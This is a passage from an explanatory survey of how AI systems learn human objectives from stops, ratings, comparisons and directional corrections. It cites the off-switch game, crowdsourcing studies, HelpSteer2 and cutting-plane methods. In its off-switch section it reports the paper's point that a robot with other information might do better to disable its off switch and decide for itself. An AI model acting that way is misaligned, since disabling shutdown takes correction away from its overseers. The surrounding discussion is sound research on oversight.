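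RIFT should be useless when its prior is a policy trained only to avoid stops. In a test, such a policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed the success rate. RIFT's advantage therefore comes from what the prior contains about the task beyond the stops.

Another test showed that ending a run can act as a penalty even if the designer doesn't intend one. The researchers set the penalty for stops to zero but treated each stop as the end of the task, so the system could earn no further reward. The system still learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT prevents this by counting the reward expected if the run had continued.

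All the supervisors in these tests were simulated, so it remains to be seen how well RIFT works with people.

### Stopping as a choice

A stop can also serve as a comparison if, as Jeon and colleagues propose, we treat it as a choice between halting and carrying on. Suppose the reader's unfinished draft has 6 for accuracy, 8 for brevity and 5 for tone, and the finished one would have 7, 3 and 5. If the reader stops the system, then

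6a + 8b + 5t > 7a + 3b + 5t, which simplifies to 5b > a.

The stop implies an inequality that leaves 90% of the cube of possible weights. Letting the system finish would have implied the opposite inequality and left only 10%. Under this interpretation, letting the system finish can reveal more than stopping it, provided the reader was paying attention and knew what the system was going to write.

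*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) also uses the timing of the stop. It assumes that the person sees the whole planned run and tries to end it at the best moment. The chance of stopping after step t is proportional to e^(β × total reward up to t), where β is the person's reliability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the total is 0 at the start and 2, 3, 1 and 2 after each of four steps. With β = 1, the person stops after the second step 52% of the time and lets the run finish 19% of the time. Someone who never made mistakes would always stop after the second step. That stop would show that the total is higher there than at the four other points, which gives four inequalities instead of one. But few people can see an AI system's entire plan and react at exactly the right moment.

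#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers when a robot that aims to benefit a person should let that person switch it off. The robot is uncertain of U, the value to the person of an action it could take. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

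A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The decision reveals the sign of U but not its size, so a stop looks the same whether the action would have been a nuisance or a disaster.

Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

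The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. In this example, if the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting immediately only if e is below 0.4. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea when to switch it off, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. More generally, the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain of U and the person makes fewer mistakes.

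Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot becomes less useful if designers make it more uncertain than the evidence justifies so that it will accept being switched off, especially if it has many possible actions. Their model covers only one decision and assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

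### What silence means

RLIF treats every step without an intervention as faultless. In the off-switch game, not pressing the switch counts as approval of the proposed action. Both interpretations require the person to be watching.

Suppose 20% of a system's pages contain a serious error, and a reader who is paying attention always stops the system when it writes one. If the reader always pays attention, a page that passes without a stop is certainly free of serious errors. If the reader pays attention only half the time, the chance of an error in such a page is

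(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 11%.

If the reader pays attention a tenth of the time, it is 18%, so silence reveals almost nothing. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) simulates people whose feedback can arrive late or not at all, and who may leave before the learner has finished learning. A learner that keeps counting silence as approval after the person has left will learn that everything it does is acceptable.

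Silence also depends on what the person expects the robot to do. *MILE* (2025) models someone who has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action. They intervene only if their own action seems considerably better than the one they expect from the robot. Someone who trusts the robot may therefore stay silent when a more suspicious person would intervene, even if both want the same thing.

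*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 runs and about 200,000 steps in total, and could take over to correct it. They intervened when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding stretch. Its latest action was, on average, about as good just before an intervention as at other times.

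A penalty on the last step before an intervention may therefore punish a reasonable action, and the absence of an intervention doesn't mean that each step was good. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a model in which people are more likely to intervene when the robot's prospects have improved by less than some threshold over the past k steps. When they used this model to simulate supervisors, the ranking of six learning methods by final success exactly matched the ranking obtained with real people. Simulations based on the quality of single actions did not reproduce that ranking exactly. However, the comparison covered only six methods, and the researchers had tuned the model on human data.

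### Combining stops with other information

Stops are more useful if something else shows what the system should do. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) use them when the reward is already known but finding a good policy would take much exploration. The supervisor ends a run when the system enters a state that an expert would avoid, and the system receives no further reward from that run. The system can then concentrate on the remaining states. In their experiments, this sometimes made learning ten or more times faster.

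If the supervisor blocks only states that the expert never enters, the best remaining policy is at least as good as the expert's. If the supervisor also blocks states that the expert sometimes enters, the loss relative to the expert is at most the length of a run times the sum of the expert's chances of entering each blocked state. For example, if a run has 100 steps, each worth at most 1, and the expert enters the only such state in 1% of runs, the loss is at most 1. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest removing the stops later so that the system can learn to use the blocked states.

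When the reward is unknown, stops can supplement demonstrations and comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1), moderately reliable at stops (β = 1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). The system chose which kind of feedback to request. It learned the objective better when it used the correct β for each kind than when it assumed β = 1 for all, mainly because it chose better requests. Which kind of feedback was most informative depended on the level of reliability.

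They also found that overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person stops a run when the total reward is 2 below its best. With β = 1, that choice is at most e⁻² ≈ 14% as likely as the best one under the true objective. With β = 5, the figure is at most 0.005%, so a learner that wrongly assumes β = 5 could reject the true objective because of one badly timed stop. Ghosal and colleagues also tested their approach on seven people, but only with demonstrations and comparisons.

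A person who can give several kinds of feedback also reveals something by choosing to stop the system. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava, with a person who could either push it onto a different path or switch it off. If every push would send the robot through lava, switching it off is the best choice, and a learner that considers why the person didn't push can be more confident that lava is bad. If a push would work and the person chooses it, the learner can infer that reaching the goal matters, since the person could have switched the robot off. Learners that used this information chose better paths in new environments. But when the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random, learners that assumed a deliberate choice did much worse.

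## Ratings or comparisons for the same amount of human time

When approvals and stops don't reveal enough, people usually have to choose between ratings and comparisons. A rating out of 100 can carry far more information than a choice between two options, but ratings may contain larger errors and take longer to give. For a fixed amount of human time, the final error depends on how noisy each answer is, how much information it carries and how many answers people can give.

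If people compared two items by rating each in their head and subtracting, ratings would contain all the information that comparisons do, since checking which of two ratings is higher gives a comparison. Ratings should then never do worse than comparisons for the same number of items.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven experiments, paid them 20 cents each, and randomly assigned them to rate items or compare them. In one experiment, workers either estimated the ages of ten people from photographs or said which person in each pair was older.

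The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known correct answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines and search results, did not, so their error is how often workers disagreed with each other. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) revised several of the figures, and the table uses the revised ones. The times are medians for a whole task.

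| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
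| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had lower error than ratings on every task except taglines, so people don't seem to compare by rating each item and subtracting. The comparison tasks were also 27–56% quicker, though the individual answers may not have been. If the ten photographs made five pairs, a comparison took 6.2 seconds, almost as long as the 7.0 seconds for a rating.

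Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers to estimate the value of every item, and repeated this 100 times. For piano notes, the average squared error was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. For spelling, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with ratings.

For distances, comparisons appeared to do far better, at 0.168 against 0.330 for ratings, but this result is doubtful. The order estimated from ratings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.085 with the true order, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. The 2014 paper also gave 46% as the error of single ratings. The 2015 paper reduced that figure to 20% but left the combined result unchanged, so the combined result may rest on the old data.

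### Where the two methods break even

To compare the methods in general, Shah and colleagues assume that a rating equals the item's true value plus a random error. They assume that the result of a comparison depends on whether the difference between the two items' true values, plus a random error, is positive or negative. Both errors follow a normal distribution. This model of comparisons is called the Thurstone model and is closely related to Bradley–Terry.

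Let R be the variance of the error in a rating and C the variance of the error in a comparison. If every item receives the same number of ratings, the average squared error per item is

R × items / answers.

They prove that the error with comparisons is also proportional to the number of items divided by the number of answers, provided there are enough answers and they cover all pairs evenly. Doubling the number of answers therefore halves the error of either method. So if comparisons are better for ten items and 1,000 answers, they should also be better for 50 items and 100,000 answers. Which method is better depends on the noise and on how far apart the items are relative to it.

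The theorem doesn't show how low the noise has to be. Even in the most favourable case, its upper limit for the error with comparisons is 400,000 times its lower limit. But we can calculate the error directly when there are many items of similar quality. Each comparison involves two items, which halves the error, while keeping only the sign of the difference multiplies it by π/2. The error with comparisons is therefore about

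(π/4) × C × items / answers.

For the same number of answers, comparisons are better if C is less than 1.27 × R. For the same amount of time, they are better if

(π/4) × C × time per comparison < R × time per rating.

The spelling task is close to the break-even point. Subtracting one rating from another combines two errors, so the difference has a variance of 2R. Under the normal distribution, an error rate of 42% means that the typical gap between two paragraphs is 0.202 standard deviations of this noise. For direct comparisons, 40% means 0.253 standard deviations. The gap is the same in both cases, so

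C / 2R = (0.202 / 0.253)² = 0.64, which gives C = 1.27 × R.

A comparison was therefore worth about as much as a rating, which agrees with the near-tie in the combined estimates. The comparison task took 60% as long as rating the eight paragraphs, so a comparison was quicker than a rating if there were at least five pairs. There probably were, because linking eight paragraphs on one scale takes at least seven comparisons, so comparisons were probably the better use of time.

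Small changes in the error rates could change this conclusion. If comparisons had also been wrong 42% of the time, C would be 2R, and comparisons would have needed 57% more answers than ratings. The calculation also assumes every pair has the same gap. It is unreliable when gaps are large relative to the noise, because choices are then nearly unanimous.

The error also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues proved that comparing every item with one common item is about as good as comparing all pairs. Comparing items only with their neighbours in a chain is much worse, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade later proved tighter lower limits on the error for any given choice of pairs.

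Shah and colleagues recommend running a pilot to choose between ratings and comparisons. A researcher can collect a few of each on questions with known answers and estimate the noise in both.

### When comparing takes longer

In a study of simulated robots, people gave ratings faster than comparisons. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 people to teach a robot to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single video clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order. People gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took about 60% longer.

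These ratings had only two levels, such as "good" and "bad", so they were effectively approvals. Choosing one of two buttons is quicker than estimating the distance between two cities in miles, and a comparison requires watching two clips instead of one. These two differences probably explain why the result is the reverse of the one from Mechanical Turk.

Robots trained on the ratings did about as well as robots trained on the comparisons, or better. But only seven people taught each of the two tasks with a numerical measure of success, and one person's ratings produced a robot that barely worked. In questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, but liked the two methods equally.

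Long documents are an extreme case, because nearly all the time is spent reading. If someone reads two new reports for every comparison, a comparison takes twice as long as a rating, and C has to be below 0.64 × R for comparisons to be better. With the noise levels of the spelling task, comparisons would need twice as much time as ratings to reach the same accuracy. But a reader who has finished nine reports and can remember them can compare many of the 36 possible pairs in little extra time.

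However, asking about every pair soon becomes impractical. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair of settings in each situation. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, which left less than 12 seconds per comparison.

### How ratings go wrong

The calculations above assume that rating errors are independent and so average out, but differences between people's scales don't average out. When Zhao and colleagues asked experts to mark paintings from 1 to 5, the average mark ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous. One expert gave the extreme marks, 1 and 5, to only 10% of paintings, while another gave them to 81%.

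Suppose the strictest expert gives one painting 3 and the most generous gives another 3.5. The second painting has the higher mark, but the first was above its judge's average and the second was below. Subtracting each person's average corrects this if everyone judged a similar set of paintings. If one expert received better paintings, the subtraction removes a real difference. A comparison avoids the problem because the same judge sees both paintings, so any generosity applies to both.

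One person's scale can also drift. Someone who has watched a robot fall fifty times may rate its first clumsy step highly, then rate the same step much lower after seeing the robot run. Fatigue can have a similar effect.

Ratings also bunch together. On a five-point scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is clearly better. This gets worse as AI systems improve, because once most responses receive the top mark, raters cannot record that a new one is even better.

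### How comparisons go wrong

Comparisons can't show whether either option is good enough, so a system relying on them could keep choosing the better of two inadequate options.

Comparisons can also form a loop. A reader might prefer draft A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because of its tone. No set of scores can reproduce all three answers. But a single loop is weak evidence that the reader's preferences really conflict, because choosing at random among three equally good drafts produces a loop a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible sets of answers). Ratings never produce loops, but the same inconsistency may appear in them as noise.

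Comparisons are least reliable when the two options are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

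Experts also disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. They disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even so, the experts' and ordinary crowdworkers' answers produced the same ranking of six AI models, since much of the noise in single answers averages out over thousands of pairs. But with ten models, a similar disturbance changed the ranking 86% of the time.

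Allowing ties doesn't necessarily help. The experts who compared paintings for Zhao and colleagues declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Some may have used ties to avoid a hard decision. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tries to prevent this in AI judges by telling them to choose unless two responses are truly indistinguishable. But if two options really are equal, forcing a choice adds only noise.

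### Using ratings only for their order

Some of the problems with ratings come from treating the numbers as measurements. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings. The earlier method of White and colleagues divides the range of possible returns into one band for each rating and pushes each run's predicted return towards the middle of the band for its rating, so two runs rated "good" get nearly the same predicted return even if one was much better.

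The new method, called R4, repeats four steps:

1. Pick one run from each rating class, such as one "bad", one "neutral" and one "good".
2. Use the reward model to predict the return of each.
3. Rank the predictions, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the squared difference between these ranks and the person's ratings.

Suppose a person rates three runs 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and it falls to zero when the model puts the first run above the third. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so they don't indicate which way to adjust the model during training. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly as the predictions change.

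Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true objective, an objective minimizes this loss exactly when it places every higher-rated run above every lower-rated one. R4 therefore leaves the same candidate objectives as comparing every pair of runs with different ratings. Rating 100 runs, with 20 in each of five classes, orders 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. When ratings contain errors, R4 can still recover the right order as long as better runs receive higher ratings on average.

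In simulations, Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Of the six robot tasks, R4 learned faster than all the other methods on three and reached a higher final return on four. A rating and a comparison each counted as one answer, although a person would have to watch two clips to make a comparison. R4 also had its own way of choosing clips and timing the questions, so the results don't isolate the effect of using ratings.

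The researchers then recruited eight people to rate clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and used between 4 and 12. They could add a lower or higher class later and skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers trained separate reward models on 100 of each person's ratings, so differences between people's scales did not affect the models.

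| Task | People | Final return, R4 | Final return, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping robot | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

R4 did better on both tasks, with higher returns than the earlier method. Participants who answered a questionnaire put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that R4 makes better use of human ratings than the earlier method did, but nobody made comparisons, so we don't know whether those people would have done better with them.

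### Rating and comparing the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same AI responses to compare the two formats. Annotators first rated two responses to a prompt on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. They then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but could say that neither response was valid. At least three people usually judged each pair.

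Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is direct evidence of bunching, because the comparisons showed differences that the five-point scale did not.

Agreement between annotators is harder to interpret. The raw comparisons scored 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs on which people still disagreed or had no clear preference. Helpfulness ratings in the original dataset scored 0.791, but the higher figure for comparisons doesn't show that they were less noisy, because of this filtering.

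Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the ratings, the comparisons or both. They tested how often each model picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, stronger preferences count for more | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |

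The difference between 93.0% and 92.7% could easily be due to chance. Comparisons did worse when the model used only their direction, which suggests that the grades of strength contained useful information. Using both formats worked best, but the gain over ratings alone was small. Annotators gave their ratings just before comparing the same responses, so their comparisons may have been unusually careful, and the experiment doesn't show which format is the better use of their time.

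A model trained on ratings is also more practical to use because its scores usually lie between 0 and 4 and mean the same thing for every prompt. A developer can therefore discard every response below 3. The best comparison-trained model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and can only be compared between responses to the same prompt.

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as its predecessor. Over half involve science, programming or languages other than English. Agreement was similar, at 0.890.

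### AI judges

Developers often use an AI system to judge other systems' work, and AI judges can have the same trouble with scores as people. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two AI judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, on descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land. Each judge scored descriptions individually, ranked them in groups and compared them in pairs. The researchers checked the answers against the reward the craft later earned, using 6,792 pairs for scores and rankings and 823 for direct comparisons.

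Both judges were more accurate when ranking descriptions than when scoring them, and the difference was larger for Flash, the stronger judge. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. When scoring, Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs were ties. The researchers counted a tie as half right, which limited Flash's scoring accuracy to 75% at most. When Flash ranked the descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs were ties.

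Comparing didn't help when the judge's goal differed from the reward. Both judges ranked pairs almost perfectly when one of the two landers had crashed. But when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward only 62–66% of the time, apparently because the stated goal and the reward treated these outcomes differently.

AI judges may also favour a response because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that measured a position bias of 25–75% in the AI judges of the time, whereas their own annotators preferred the second response only 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. A developer can reduce this bias by asking about each pair in both orders, but that doubles the number of judgments needed.

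### A rule for choosing

- If the decision depends on whether an outcome is good enough, ask for ratings or approvals. This rests on the identifiability results.
- If only the order matters, try both formats on a small sample and choose the one with less noise per minute. This rests on the theorem of Shah and colleagues, which assumes independent errors, and on a break-even formula for items of similar quality.
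- If each outcome takes a long time to read or watch and people will judge it only once, start with ratings. This rests mainly on arithmetic, supported by one study of short video clips. Nobody in these studies timed both formats on long documents.
- If several people share the work, or most outcomes would receive the same mark, use comparisons. This rests on the experts' marks for paintings, the preferences between equally rated responses and the bunched scores of one AI judge.
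- If there is time for both, rate everything and then compare outcomes with the same rating. This rests on a gain of 0.7 percentage points on one benchmark, so it is the weakest part of the rule.

When the size of an improvement matters as well as its direction, researchers can supplement either ratings or comparisons by asking people to grade how strongly they prefer an option or say how much they would pay for it.

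## Learning an objective from direction-only corrections

Ratings and comparisons show how good outcomes are, but not how to improve them. Someone watching a robot carry a mug too high above a table may be unable to score the motion or compare it with a better one, but can still say "lower". Each directional correction rules out some candidate objectives, and cutting-plane methods from mathematical optimisation can use a series of corrections to estimate the objective's weights.

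### Guess, ask, cut, repeat

A cutting-plane method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a point inside the candidate set as the current guess.
2. Get an answer that divides the candidates along a plane through the guess.
3. Discard the candidates on the wrong side.
4. Choose a new guess from those that remain.

Comparisons can supply the answers. Suppose the reader's weights on accuracy, brevity and tone are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The learner first guesses the centre of the cube, where all three weights are 0.5. Someone with those weights would be indifferent to giving up a point of accuracy for a point of brevity, so the learner offers the reader that exchange. The reader refuses, so the weight on accuracy must be greater than the weight on brevity (a > b), which leaves half the cube.

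The average of the remaining candidates has a = 0.67 and b = 0.33, so the learner offers two points of brevity for one of accuracy. The reader refuses again, so a > 2b. In the next average, a is four times b, so the learner offers four points of brevity for one of accuracy. The reader accepts, which means a < 4b. After three answers, the candidate set is an eighth of the cube, and a/b must be between 2 and 4.

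The guess should be near the middle of the set. A cut near the edge may remove almost all of the set or almost none of it, and the learner can't know in advance which. No rule for choosing the guess can guarantee that less than half the volume remains after a cut, by the argument behind the counting bound in the first section.

### Which centre to guess

There are several ways to define the middle of a set. The centre of gravity is the average position of all the candidates. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that a cut through it leaves at most

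1 − (r/(r + 1))ʳ

of the volume, where r is the number of weights. This is 58% with three weights and 59% with four, and it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The worst case is a cone, cut parallel to its base. The part between the cut and the tip is then a copy of the whole cone at r/(r + 1) of its size, so it has (r/(r + 1))ʳ of the volume, and an unlucky answer removes only that part.

However, computing the centre of gravity exactly is #P-hard even for simple shapes, according to *A Cutting-plane Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2021), so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. A learner can instead approximate the centre by taking a random walk through the candidate set and averaging the points it visits.

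The ellipsoid method avoids the problem by tracking a simpler shape. *A Faster Cutting Plane Method* (2015) credits it to Shor, to Nemirovskii and Yudin, and to Khachiyan, and dates it to 1979. The learner draws an ellipsoid around the candidate set, cuts it through its centre, and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half. Each new ellipsoid includes some points that earlier answers ruled out, so progress is slow. The number of answers needed grows with the square of r, but *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that each step takes less computation than in any later method.

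Jin and colleagues, whose work on robots appears in the first section, take as their guess the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the candidate set. Standard software can find this ellipsoid efficiently. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside, called the Chebyshev centre, is even faster to compute, but it depends on the units. If someone scored accuracy from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the candidate set would change shape. The ellipsoid would stretch or shrink with it, but a ball has to stay round, so its centre could correspond to a different guess.

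#### How much the inscribed ellipsoid guarantees

Jin and colleagues base their guarantee on a 1988 theorem that a cut through this centre leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights. With four weights, at most 75% remains.

The formula doesn't hold for every r, though. With two weights, it implies that at most half the area will remain after a cut. But if the candidate set is a triangle, the centre of its largest inscribed ellipse is also its centre of gravity, and a cut through that point parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area. With three weights, the formula's limit is 67% of the volume, but a cone with a suitably rounded tip can leave 69%. The limit may also be too low for some sets with four or more weights.

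There is a firmer guarantee for the volume of the ellipsoid itself. In 1990 Khachiyan proved that after a cut through the centre, the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining part has at most 84.4% of the old one's volume, and conjectured that the true limit was √e/2, or 82.4%. Zhou, Zou and Liu (2026), in *A Spectral Proof of Khachiyan's Ellipsoid Conjecture*, proved the conjecture for any number of weights, with a proof that an AI language model had found under human direction. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, then found the exact limit for each r from 2 upwards:

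½ × (r/(r − 1))^((r−1)/2).

This is 77.0% with four weights and 81.4% with twenty.

An older theorem of Fritz John turns this into a guarantee about the candidate set. If we scale the inscribed ellipsoid by a factor of r about its centre, it contains the whole set. The set's volume is therefore at most rʳ times the ellipsoid's, so it must eventually shrink at the same rate.

### Turning a correction into a cut

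Suppose a robot carries a mug z centimetres above a table, and its cost is

cost = w × z² + (z − 10)².

The first term penalises height, because the mug would break if it fell. The second pulls the mug towards 10 cm, where the robot has to hand it over, and the designer has fixed its weight at 1. The cost is lowest at z = 10/(1 + w). The person's true w is 1.5, so they want the mug at 4 cm, but they couldn't state that weight.

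The robot knows only that w lies between 0 and 4. It guesses 2 and carries the mug at 3.3 cm. The person says "higher", so w must be below 2. The robot guesses 1 and carries the mug at 5 cm. The person says "lower", so w must be above 1. The robot then guesses 1.5, which happens to be the true value of w.

With one weight, this is binary search. Jin and colleagues extend it to many weights and to motions with many steps. The cost of a motion is a weighted sum of features, added up over all steps, plus a final cost for ending in the wrong place. A correction is a small change, a, to the robot's controls at some moment. They assume that it satisfies

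−∇J(θ*) · a > 0,

where θ* stands for the true weights and ∇J(θ*) is the gradient, a list of how fast the true cost rises as each control increases. In other words, a small enough step in the direction of the correction lowers the cost. Making the correction longer or shorter doesn't change the sign of the left-hand side, so only its direction matters.

The gradient is also a weighted sum, in which each weight multiplies the rate of change of its feature. The assumption therefore becomes a linear inequality on the weights:

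h · θ* + b < 0.

Here h lists how fast the correction changes each feature, and b is how fast it changes the final cost. The robot can calculate both from a model of its own movements. When the mug is at 5 cm, lowering it reduces z² at a rate of 10 and increases (z − 10)² at a rate of 10. If "lower" is an improvement, then −10w + 10 < 0, so w > 1.

#### Why the cut passes through the guess

The boundary in this example, w = 1, was also the robot's guess. Jin and colleagues prove that this always happens. The robot's motion is already the best one for its guess, so a tiny correction in any direction doesn't affect the cost under that guess. The guess therefore lies on the boundary between the candidates under which the correction lowers the cost and those under which it raises it.

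This is a practical advantage over comparisons. In the example with the reader, the learner had to design an exchange that someone with the guessed weights would be indifferent to, and a fixed set of drafts might not contain one. With corrections, the robot only has to act on its guess, and any valid correction produces a cut through that guess, at an angle determined by the correction.

The proof requires that no constraint is holding the motion in place. If the mug is already resting on the table, the robot may be there only because it can't go any lower. A small change could then make the motion better or worse even under the robot's own guess about the objective.

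The complete procedure is:

1. Start with a box of weights large enough to contain the true ones.
2. Find the largest ellipsoid inside the candidate set and take its centre as the guess.
3. Plan and carry out the best motion for that guess.
4. Let the person correct the motion, and record the direction and the moment.
5. Calculate h and b, and discard every candidate that violates the inequality.
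6. Repeat until the candidate set is small enough.

The person can make several corrections during one run, and the robot averages them into a single cut. The average has to point towards an improvement, but the individual corrections don't. If the average points the wrong way, the cut removes the true weights, and later corrections can't restore them.

The person giving corrections must also have a consistent aim. If a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, whether "left" is the correct feedback may depend on which side the person wants it to take. Jin and colleagues' method still works when there are several good motions, provided the person always steers towards the same one.

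### Recovering the scale

Directional corrections usually leave the scale of the weights unknown, as comparisons between drafts did. This method recovers the scale because the final cost has a known weight, as the price of a draft did in the section on approvals.

Suppose the designer hadn't fixed the weight on the second term, so that the cost was

cost = w₁ × z² + w₂ × (z − 10)².

The best height would then be 10/(1 + w₁/w₂), which depends only on the ratio of the weights. If the person said "lower" when the mug was at 5 cm, the robot would learn that w₁ > w₂. Someone with weights of 3 and 2 would give the same corrections as someone with weights of 1.5 and 1, no matter how many times the robot asked.

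When there is no final cost, b is zero in the general inequality, and every cut passes through the origin as well as the guess. So if a set of weights satisfies the inequality, every positive multiple of it does too. As with comparisons, the designer can fix one weight and learn the others relative to it.

### How many corrections it takes

Let R be the largest size that any weight could have, positive or negative. The starting box then has a volume of at most (2R)ʳ. Jin and colleagues stop when the volume of the candidate set is at most (2ε)ʳ, the volume of a cube with sides of 2ε. If each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/r, the method needs no more than

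K = r log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

cuts.

They tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright. The four weights applied to the angle, its square, the square of the speed and the square of the torque, and a known final cost penalised the pendulum for not being upright and still at the end. With R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives

K = 4 × log 50 / (−log 0.75) = 15.65 / 0.288 = 54.4,

or 55 after rounding up. Using the centre of gravity, which leaves at most 63%, would take at most 35 cuts. No method could guarantee the same reduction in volume with fewer than 23.

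The table compares the guarantees for four weights and for twenty, with R/ε fixed at 50. The last row combines Zhou's limit with John's theorem, so it doesn't rely on the doubtful formula.

| Guarantee | 4 weights | 20 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | 23 | 113 |
| Centre of gravity | 35 | 171 |
| Inscribed ellipsoid, using 1 − 1/r | 55 | 1,526 |
| Inscribed ellipsoid, using Zhou's limit | 77 | About 590 |

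With many weights, K grows roughly with r² because 1 − 1/r approaches 1. Zhou's limit never exceeds 82.4%, so the last row grows more slowly, roughly with r log r. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives the same growth rate for the inscribed-ellipsoid method. The method may therefore be more practical than K suggests for objectives with dozens of weights, although with only four weights the guaranteed bound is higher than 55.

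Jin and colleagues' formula also overstates the size of the starting box. It lets each weight range from −5 to 5, but the pendulum's weights started between 0 and 5, in a box with a sixteenth of the volume. With the smaller box, the formula gives 45, 29 and 19 instead of 55, 35 and 23.

A computer generated the corrections from true weights of 0.5 each. Each correction indicated only whether the torque should be higher or lower at one random moment in a run. In a comparison on the same pendulum, the learned weights settled close to the true ones after around 20 corrections, and the motion settled close to the true motion after about 10. The corrections were always right, so the experiment tests the method under ideal conditions.

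### Small volume is not small error

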